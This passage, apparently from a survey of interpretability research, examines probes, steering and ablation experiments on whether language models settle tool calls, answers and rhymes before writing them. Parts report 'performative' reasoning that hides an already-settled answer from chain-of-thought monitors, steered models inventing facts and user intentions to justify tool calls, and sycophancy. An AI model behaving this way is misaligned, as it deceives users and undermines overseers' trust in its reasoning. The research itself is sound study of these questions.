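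| Model and mode | When2Call: calls removed (%) | When2Call: calls added (%) | BFCL: calls removed (%) | BFCL: calls added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM, with reasoning | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

The added calls are stronger evidence than the lost ones, because a damaged model might easily fail to write a tool call but is unlikely to write one by accident. Vectors of similar length from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions, so the effect is specific to the direction. This control would be stronger if those vectors had disturbed the models as much as the tool vector did.

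Unlike Cox and colleagues, this team steered the model while it read the prompt as well as while it wrote. The steering therefore changed the state that the probe reads, but also the states at every other position. Qwen's decisions changed more often when it reasoned first, which gave the vector many more tokens to act on. This suggests that the reasoning contributed a good deal to the effect.

Steering also changed the content of the reasoning. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally replied that it could not. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models classified the When2Call replies in which steering had made Qwen add a tool call. They agreed on the category for 58 replies, and in 53 of those they found that Qwen had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call. The researchers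 describe this as rationalisation of a decision already made. But the same replies would result if steering changed the reasoning and the reasoning then produced the call. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) checks for direct bias in steering vectors that control which tool a model calls. Across eight models, the vectors switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of held-out tool pairs. At every layer, the researchers compared these vectors with a direction built from the output weights of the tools' names, which would work only by raising a name's score. They conclude that the model makes part of the choice before the output layer. A similar comparison would help with the yes/no tasks.

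A reasoning model's decision is not always readable in advance. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read its decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text-only baseline. When the model reasoned first, the probe's AUROC stayed close to the text baseline for most of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only after the reasoning ended. This is consistent with the decision forming during the reasoning, although the evidence again comes only from decoding.

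### Answers readable during the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the final answer through the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting which of four options the model would choose:

- **Probe:** an attention probe, which combines the states at all tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each.
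- **Forced answer:** cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once.
- **Monitor:** another language model that reads the reasoning so far and says which option, if any, it points to.

On a version of MMLU, where many questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but continues to reason without disclosing it.

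Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU replies, the attention probe averaged 88%, while a linear probe on single states scored only 32%, not far above chance. The answer is therefore not readable from every token, and a null result from a single-token probe would have been misleading. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%. The researchers take this to mean that their probe reads the answer rather than computing it, but the control cannot establish that, because a probe trained on random labels has nothing to compute.

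The gap between the probe and the monitor is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor was told not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" when the reasoning showed no clear preference. A text reader allowed to solve an easy question might have predicted the model's answer just as early as the probe.

Forcing the model to answer early comes closer to a causal test, because it removes the rest of the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the remaining text to reach it. But the model may have worked out the answer from the question when it was forced to respond, so the result does not show that it had already stored an answer, or that it would have used a stored answer at the end of its full reasoning. The study did not intervene on the activations.

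This limitation does not matter for saving computation. On MMLU, stopping when the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The probe itself supplied the final answers in that test, so the saving does not depend on whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested the influence of the written text more directly. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. On average, this sentence came nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. They excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so their results concern cases where the text was likely to matter.

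They then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition maths problems. When 20% of the numbers were changed, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after. When half were changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the runs with early changes ended at the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which to correct itself. Still, the final answer clearly depends on the text before the boundary. This makes it unlikely that the model fixed its answer before reasoning and ignored what it wrote, at least on problems like these.

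A model may also later abandon an answer that can be read early. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the model stated its choice, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of 16 replies that went on to recommend walking, and in 5 of 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated prompts, it answered "walk" 17% of the time.

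If those readings are right, the internal preference for walking did not determine the conclusion in the replies that recommended driving. This is only a hint, because the sample is tiny and covers one question and one layer. The oracle's success also depended on how its question was worded. At positions that already included the model's choice to walk, it succeeded in 2 of 16 cases with an open question and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

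### When the probe reads the next candidate

A model often mentions several possible answers in its reasoning before settling on one. Just before it writes one of these answers, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe for the final answer could therefore succeed at these positions because the model is about to write that answer, even if it has not yet settled on it.

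Han and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict the final answer on a synthetic reasoning task with several candidates. They used correct replies in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and probed the activations at the token just before the first wrong mention. For Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next mention had an accuracy of 0.966, against a chance level of 0.234. A probe trained on the same activations to predict the final answer reached 0.221, against a chance level of 0.186. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 for the next mention and 0.240 for the final answer.

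The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before Qwen first named the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Someone who looked only at the peak might mistake a signal about the next word for evidence that the model had already settled on its answer.

The order reversed in a test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe. At positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the probe for the next mention beat its own by 0.230. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer in 79.8% of cases and the correct answer in 11.5%, so it followed the model's choice even when that choice was wrong. It also beat its baseline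 by 0.402 before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter, so it was not just repeating recent text.

Part of this difference may arise because the final answer stays the same throughout a reply while the next mention keeps changing. The two experiments also differed in model, task, positions and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors but do not say what caused the reversal, because some of their probes failed to train on the synthetic task. Experimenters need to check each time whether the next mention explains an answer probe's success, though it does not explain every such success.

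The same team tried to find out whether these signals affect what the model writes. They first steered Qwen3.5-4B's states at layer 20 in the direction that would most increase the probe's preference for another candidate. As a check on the method, they had specified in advance that steering the state at the point where the model writes its answer should change the answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases.

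The push changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at other positions, so it did affect the model. But if a method cannot change the answer even at the point where the model is writing it, its failure elsewhere is not evidence about whether the model uses an earlier signal. Han and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusion, and they do not count the failure as evidence against Cox and colleagues' steering results.

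They then swapped whole states at layer 20. In each case, they took the state just before the model mentioned one candidate and replaced it with a state from elsewhere in the same reply. The table shows which candidate the model mentioned next.

| State pasted in | Donor's candidate (%) | Original candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From just before another candidate | 70.0 | 27.7 |
| From a random position | 8.6 | 52.4 |
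| From another mention of the same candidate | 0.6 | 98.2 |
| Original state plus noise of matching size | 0.3 | 99.0 |

The controls show that the effect depends on which candidate the donor has. The swap succeeds about as often as expected for any swap made just before a word.

The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped replies, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Han and colleagues stop short of concluding that the final answer is independent of these states, because the experiment was exploratory and they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none. The experiment could also have missed a dependence, because the donor state came from the same reply as the state it replaced. That reply has only one final answer, so any record of the answer would probably have been the same in both states. A test of such a record would need a donor state from a run that is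 about to mention the same candidate but ends in a different answer.

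## Testing whether a planned word shapes the words before it

The tests on length and final answers measured whether an intervention changed the outcome. If a model plans backward, replacing the goal it represents should also change the words leading up to the outcome, and those words should suit the new goal.

A changed path is weak evidence by itself, because almost any disturbance changes some of the words. Suppose a model writes the words c_A on the way to goal A, and c_B after an experimenter has replaced A with B. If the path fits the new goal, then

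P(B | c_B) > P(B | c_A)

If a planned word shapes the words before it, then a planned word B should be easier to predict from the words written to lead to B than from the words written to lead to another planned word, A. For "an accountant" and "a bookkeeper", the only word before the planned word is the article, and "bookkeeper" fits after "a" but not after "an".

Word association alone could produce earlier words that fit the planned word, without the model working backward from it. For example, a vector for "green" might make the associated word "meadow" more likely, and a line about a meadow could then easily end in "green".

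### Couplets in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined its activations with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers. In the simplest version, it takes one MLP's input h, turns it into a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and predicts the MLP's output:

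z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it most and by the tokens it makes more likely. To intervene, they change z to z′ and add W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's real output.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contained "like a", a comparison that suits an animal. The researchers also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which had activated other features that promote comparisons. They then replaced both planned words with "green", which worked only when they made the change at the line break.

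They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This rate counts only the endings, not whether the earlier words led up to them. In some examples they did, as when a poem about moonlight moved on to a green meadow, but a poem about a bot just ended by calling it helpful and green. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some features. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

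Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a similar test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test uses the Jacobian lens, a method that gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, based on the average effect that small changes in the state have on the model's chance of writing that token, immediately or later. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction the state contains and exchange the two amounts. For example, a state with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would have 1 unit of "fight" and 5 of "light" after the swap, and the rest of the state would stay the same.

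After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". Both endings rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word but not the rhyme. "Morning light" is also a more natural phrase than "coming light".

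The couplet is a worked example without a success rate. The researchers made the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning", so the direction for "light" may have made "morning" more likely by association. On factual questions, they found that swapping an intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence against a direct effect on those answers, but it doesn't settle whether the swap had a direct effect on "morning".

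### "A" or "an" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested for direct effects in a simpler setting, where only one word leads up to the planned word. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation began with "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

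Hanna and Ameisen classed a transcoder feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last prompt token and either it made the expected noun more likely or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then set these features to zero in examples that the model had got right, and multiplied them by five in examples that it had got wrong.

Zeroing made the model less likely to write a correct "an", and boosting made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither had much effect on "a", probably because "a" is the more common article, so a model can choose it by default and needs the noun only to switch to "an".

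Boosting features gives better evidence than zeroing them, as with the tool calls that steering added, because damaging the model is unlikely to make it write a correct "an". The controls support this, since zeroing the same number of randomly chosen active features sometimes hurt performance, while boosting random features did not improve it.

An "accountant" feature could still promote "an" directly, if the vector it adds to the state raises that token's score. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others at their original values, which blocks any effect that passes through later features. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

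When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same kind of feature in ordinary stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but much less often put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the features do not promote articles directly. The result also shows that injecting a planned word does not always make a model write earlier words that fit it.

### Verbs and other languages

The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing the article would involve no planning. To address this, Hanna and Ameisen used sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when the answer was one. Smaller models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result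 when choosing the verb. Zeroing and boosting had the expected effects on "is".

Their test on the Spanish articles "el" and "la" mostly failed. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions did little because few planning features were active.

Results in Chinese were mixed. Chinese nouns take measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced one noun's features with another's. The models switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. With other features frozen, the effect was about half as large, so much of it was direct. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the nouns' features promote them directly.

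### Couplets in Qwen-3

Longer paths gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly in about 60% of them, or 80% if only the vowel had to match.

In the larger models, the second line usually began with little sign of planning. Near its end, "near end of line" features became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where other features marked the line's end and rhyme features represented its sound. Attention then carried that sound to the second line.

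Several interventions support this account:

- Boosting the end-of-line features early in the second line made the model end the line too soon.
- Suppressing them after the rhyme made the line run on.
- Suppressing them at the end of the first line reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets that the model had originally rhymed every time.
- Boosting the near-end features early in the second line made the rhyme arrive more than two words early in all but the smallest model. Sometimes it also repeated, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

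This mechanism looks more like a late lookup than a plan for the whole line. To test for a plan directly, Hanna and Ameisen steered the models at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their usual strength. The larger models produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. The words before the rhyme also changed, and in the two largest models they changed more than under ordinary random sampling.

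To test whether the new words fitted the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and asked the model to supply it. While they steered towards the new rhyme, the model produced it about equally often from either line. So steering had changed the earlier words, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely.

Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 100% of cases from the original line and about 60% from the steered one. The first figure is inflated because Hanna and Ameisen included only couplets that the model originally rhymed correctly, so the gap may not mean that the original path fits the original rhyme better. Their results for the larger models still lean slightly towards backward planning.

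### Planning a short phrase

In a few of the largest model's couplets, a feature for a specific word became active slightly before that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested such features by multiplying their usual strength by three to seven while the models continued fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

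The researchers asked whether the output contained the target word, whether it was coherent, and whether the words before the target had changed to suit it. They used Claude to judge coherence and checked the fit by hand. In one successful case, the original continuation had a girl see a cat and start to follow it, while the new one had her see a cat "in the night". Other successful continuations contained "recurring dream" or "American dream".

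At most 10% of outputs met all three criteria, even in the 14-billion-parameter model. When outputs were coherent and contained the target, larger models more often put fitting words before it. Hanna and Ameisen think that larger models may be starting to plan short phrases, but say they are highly uncertain.

### Rhymes and answers in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion, reporting implicit planning in all 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", with 85 first lines per group to compute the steering vectors and 20 to test them. Each vector was 1.5 times the average difference between two groups. They added it at a single token and layer, choosing the combination that worked best for each model and pair of groups.

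Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one, except in the models that rhymed worst. The words before the rhyme were then scored with steering switched off. The model saw only the second line, without its last word, and supplied the missing word. If the planned rhyme shaped the line, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than it would complete lines written for other rhymes that way.

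Every model beat this chance level on its unsteered lines. Steered lines led to the new rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This is the strongest evidence for their side, because the missing word can be predicted only from the path. But the average difference between two groups of lines may include meaning as well as sound. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" probably mention darkness and stars more often than lines that end in "king" or "ring". A vector that brings night-time imagery into the second line would make "light" easier to predict even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by balancing the words in some groups.

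They also steered the answers to questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?" between "an elephant" and "a whale". In all 23 models, the article shifted towards the one that fits the new noun. This result resembles Hanna and Ameisen's, but the experiment lacked their frozen-feature control. The two sets of questions lead to different articles as well as different nouns, so the vector might include the article itself.

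Maar and colleagues addressed this problem with a small test on Gemma3 27B, using questions about how many objects were left, where the answer was one or three. When they steered from three towards one, the model wrote "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. On one question, the rates were 93% and 58%. Simply adding "is" to that prompt never produced "1", so the vector must have changed more than the verb. But steering from one towards three changed the verb in 52.8% of cases and never changed the number, which is also what would happen if the vector affected only the verb.

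### Criteria that can reject planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria for deciding whether a model is planning or improvising. They apply two tests to features from a sparse autoencoder:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's direction, read through the model's final step, ranks a later token among its top candidates.
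- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the target, and the target disappears from the output.

A feature that passes both tests counts as planning. If the feature encodes the target but affects it only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising. The procedure is inconclusive if the target already appears in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense.

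The team first looked for the features that account for each next token, keeping enough of them to recover at least 60% of the original prediction. They then tested groups of features that pointed to the same later token. On the carrot couplet, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group passed both tests. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote that word.

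They also ran the procedure on 60 programming tasks that this model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the other 36 were unclear. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" that would select that element was active before the model wrote the comma introducing the sorting rule. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

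These criteria are useful because they can give a negative result, but a positive result does not establish that the path fits the goal. If suppressing a feature changes the next token for any reason, the text may go in another direction and never reach the target. In the sorting example, suppressing a feature that only promoted the comma would have the same effect. Injecting a different goal would be more informative, because the experimenter could check whether the model wrote code suited to that goal.

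Another example shows how a false positive could arise. Nainani and colleagues gave a model the task of computing a tetrahedral number, and they trace a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. That word comes right after "Write a function to", before the prompt has named the task. The state at "find" can't depend on later words, so it can't contain a plan specific to that formula. The feature at "find" may affect the code without representing a plan for it.

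### Where the disagreement comes from

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, as did Maar and colleagues, and both studies included the 14-billion-parameter model, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement over couplets. The studies do differ in the goals they change, the positions where they intervene and the way they score the path.

| Study | Goal | Position | Test of the path |
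|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | A rhyme | End of the first line | The steered line should favour the new rhyme more than the original line does, with steering on |
| Maar and colleagues, couplets | A rhyme | Last word of the first line, or the line break | The steered line should lead to the new rhyme without the first line or steering |
| Nainani and colleagues | A specific token | An earlier position where a matching feature is active | At least one word on the way should change, and the target should disappear |

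Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a goal. A model may favor words that end in "-ight" without selecting "night" in particular. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering between whole rhyme groups worked better. Maar and colleagues can therefore find planning in a 1-billion-parameter model while Nainani and colleagues find none for "habit" in a model twice that size.

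The steering position matters most for claims about where a plan is stored. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but it would also work in a model that attends to that word only when it generates the rhyme. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui also found an effect at the line break in Gemma3 27B by swapping states.

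Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only the line break or only the last word, but not when they blocked both. Either position can therefore supply the rhyme if the other is unavailable.

Steering at the last word can show whether the model adapts the words leading up to the rhyme, even if the last word is a poor place to look for a stored plan. The studies disagree about whether the model does this, mainly because they scored it differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering in place, and either may influence the rhyme more than the words in between do. Suppose steering succeeds in 40 couplets out of 100 regardless of those words, and the original rhyme is hard to change in the other 60. Words that lean slightly towards the new rhyme would then change few endings. Maar and colleagues' test removed the first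 line and the steering, so the same slight lean could be enough to produce a result above chance.

The two studies agree more in their internal evidence than in their conclusions. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the planned rhyme. In four examples, replacing only these heads' outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line. This fits the late lookup and short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Both studies therefore provide stronger evidence for planning a few words ahead than for planning a whole line.

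An experimenter could measure that distance by removing more of each line before scoring it. If the steered line still favours the new rhyme without its last five words, the model began adapting the line before those words. If the preference disappears when the last two words are removed, the model planned only a short phrase. The two rhyme words should also be close in meaning, so that a change of topic doesn't explain the result.

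## When the tests disagree, and what each pattern allows one to claim

A representation can pass one causal test and fail another even when both tests were done correctly. Swapping it may change the reply while removing it has no effect, or vice versa. Both patterns have simple causes, which an experimenter has to know before deciding what to claim.

### Two copies of one decision

Suppose a model stores its choice between outcomes A and B in two numbers, a and b. Both are 1 in a run that leads to A and −1 in a run that leads to B. A later layer adds them and produces A if the sum is above 0.5. The table shows what happens to an A run.

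| Change to the A run | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | A |
| Set a to zero | 1 | A |
| Replace a with −1 from a B run | 0 | B |
| Set both to zero | 0 | B |

Removing a alone suggests that the model doesn't need a, while the swap suggests that a controls the output. Both results are correct, because b is enough to keep the output at A when a is merely absent, but the swap makes a push the output towards B.

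The results also depend on the starting run. In a B run the sum is −2, and replacing a with 1 only raises it to 0, so the output stays B. Zeroing one copy or both also leaves the output at B. An experimenter who used only B runs would find that no removal or single swap changes the output, although the model uses both numbers in every run.

A second meaning of "sufficient" can add to the confusion. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient if the behaviour persists when reference values replace everything else. By that definition, each copy is sufficient for A in an A run and neither is necessary, since a = 1 and b = 0 still give A.

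### Why a swap and a removal measure different things

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this result. In the model Khemais studies, each component i adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by an amount αᵢ(x) that depends on the input x. The network then chooses between two options according to whether a weighted sum is positive or negative, and βᵢ is the weight that component i has in that sum. For a recipient x and a donor x′, the two interventions change the sum by

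swap: βᵢ(αᵢ(x′) − αᵢ(x))

removal: −βᵢ αᵢ(x)

The swap's effect depends on the difference between the two runs, while the removal's effect depends only on the level in the recipient, so neither effect limits the other. In the two-copy example, the sum in the A run is 1.5 above the threshold. The swap lowers the sum by 2, which changes the output, but the removal lowers it by only 1, which doesn't. Khemais shows how to build such cases with any number of copies greater than one.

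The proof assumes that the components' contributions add up, that removing one leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, and that the final decision is linear. The second assumption fails in real transformers, because removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Later layers may also compensate for the loss.

Khemais found the predicted gap in a small trained transformer. Swapping the output of one MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but removing the relevant directions from that MLP's weights left 57% of answers correct. The effects of the two interventions differ in degree, since the removal also broke many answers.

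The contrast looks sharper in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For one form of sycophancy, eight directions scored 0.98 for sufficiency, while necessity scores stayed below 0.07 for all three forms compared. The necessity scores are low partly because a score of 1 means as much change as zeroing the entire layer, which would disrupt almost anything the model does.

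### Necessary without carrying the content

The same two formulas explain the opposite pattern. If a component adds the same amount in every run, then αᵢ(x′) = αᵢ(x), so a swap does nothing even if a removal does a lot of damage. For example, a signal that a line of verse is ending is present in every couplet, so it can't determine which rhyme comes next, but the model may fail to rhyme without it. The end-of-line features that Hanna and Ameisen suppressed are probably of this kind.

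A swap can also seem to transfer content when it doesn't. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's normal activity at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

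Quirke then moved that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the swap had moved something about the prompt in general. Without this comparison, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of "add".

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measure how the effects of swaps and removals differ. For each component, they compute the average squared change in the model's preference for the right answer after a swap, then subtract the average squared change after zeroing. A positive result means that putting in the wrong content does more harm than removing the content.

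In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer had a clearly positive score on factual questions, where swaps did 2.31 times as much harm as zeroing. Guo and colleagues varied the donors to find out what this layer carries. The swap effect was 0.214 when the donor differed in both subject and type of question. It fell to 0.081 when the donor asked the same type of question, but only to 0.172 when the donor shared the subject, so the layer mainly carries the type of question. Attention in layer 9 showed the reverse, and its effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor shared the subject. An experimenter could vary donors in the same way to separate a planned ending from the topic that usually goes with it.

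### What an intervention can establish

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Probing supports claims about association. Swaps, removals and steering support claims about the average effect, across a set of prompts, of changing a state. A statement such as "the model would not have written 'fox' here without this representation" is a counterfactual claim about one reply, so an average effect is not enough to support it.

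A successful swap shows that a component can shift the output on the tested prompts, but not that the model depended on that component or that no other component could do the same. Averages can also hide effects on individual replies. If flattening a length direction makes half the replies 50 tokens longer and the other half 50 tokens shorter, the average length stays the same although every reply has changed. If removing a representation lowers the share of stories about a fox from 80% to 70%, the average doesn't show which stories depended on it.

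An experimenter can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with the same random draws, change one state, and observe the outcome for that input. A doctor can't do this with a patient, who won't be at the same starting point for a second treatment. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions, but that seems too pessimistic for neural networks in this respect.

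The meaning of "without" remains open until one specifies what replaces the representation and which other parts of the network may respond. In the two-copy example, an A run would still give A without a if zero replaces a, but not if −1 does.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no neutral rule settles such questions. They list four reasonable requirements for matching real actions to interventions in a causal model, and show that any rule meeting all four is circular. An experimenter should therefore name the operation in the claim, as well as fix it beforehand. For example, the claim should be "replacing a with its value from a B run changes the output" rather than "the output depends on a", which is not testable in the same way.

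Published wording is often looser than this. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure is rough because a language model did most of the labelling, which required guessing how strongly authors meant verbs such as "encodes".

### From results to wording

Each row of the table requires the results in the rows above it, apart from the exception described below.

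| Status | Results required | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe beats a constant guess and shuffled labels on new prompts | "The attribute can be predicted from this state." |
| Decodable beyond cheap correlates | The probe also beats a good text-only predictor, and the reply's first word doesn't explain its success | "The state makes information about the attribute available that our simpler predictors did not find." |
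| Able to control the output | A swap or push well before the outcome produces the predicted change, and matched controls don't | "Changing this state in this way can change the attribute." |
| Used on ordinary inputs | Removing the natural variation, from all copies if there are several, changes replies as predicted, and a common cause doesn't explain it | "The model uses this information on prompts like these." |
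| A plan | Replacing the represented outcome also makes the words before it fit the new one, beyond any direct effect on those words | "The model plans this outcome and writes towards it." |

A result at the "used on ordinary inputs" level can meet the looser definition of a response plan if the representation is of the later outcome itself. "Forward planning" is the safer term for such a result, because it doesn't imply that the model adapted the words leading up to that outcome.

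When an intervention works but probes fail, as with function vectors, the experimenter can claim to control the model's output without claiming to know what the activations encode.

If swapping a component changes the response but removing it doesn't, the experimenter can claim only that the component can control the response, until someone has checked for copies of the same information elsewhere in the model. Ma and Rui had no removal test, but their layer-by-layer results support a somewhat stronger claim. If removal changes the response but a swap doesn't have the predicted effect, the model needs the component, but that isn't enough to call it a representation of the outcome. If a trained direction works where swapping the whole component fails, it may have activated a dormant pathway.

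A clear effect from removal may still be less specific than it looks. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used one part of the data to select five of a model's 144 attention heads and another part to test the effect of ablating them. Ablating these heads had a larger effect than ablating random heads or heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for each comparison), but the evidence that they serve the task in question was not robust.

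### Before writing "unused"

A test that finds no effect is evidence against one only if it would have detected a real effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) reports a negative result from a strict steering test, then shows that a vector controlling the output language could pass the same test. Han and colleagues' steering experiment, described earlier, failed this kind of check.

The positive control has to resemble the effect being tested and use the same model, layer and position. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed directions chosen for their influence on particular tokens. The test detected all of these removals at layer 8 of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but only 7% at layer 8 of the 410-million-parameter version. In the larger model, 93% of the removals harmed the target token less than other tokens, so the positive control had failed.

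Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a test that could not have detected moral content at the end of the prompt, where one would look for a plan. The test measured how much of a direction lies in the space spanned by three known directions for moral content. Random directions set a detection threshold of 0.557, but real moral directions, held out one at a time, scored only 0.40 to 0.47. States at that token varied along the equivalent of about 15 directions, so random directions overlapped with almost anything. A low score there is not evidence that the information is absent.

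The outcome measure can hide an effect too. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a small intervention on Qwen3-8B produced a difference of exactly zero in 2,975 of 2,988 measurements of the written text. Greedy decoding changes the text only when a different token becomes the most probable, so the intervention may have changed token probabilities without changing the text. Measuring those probabilities as well would detect such changes.

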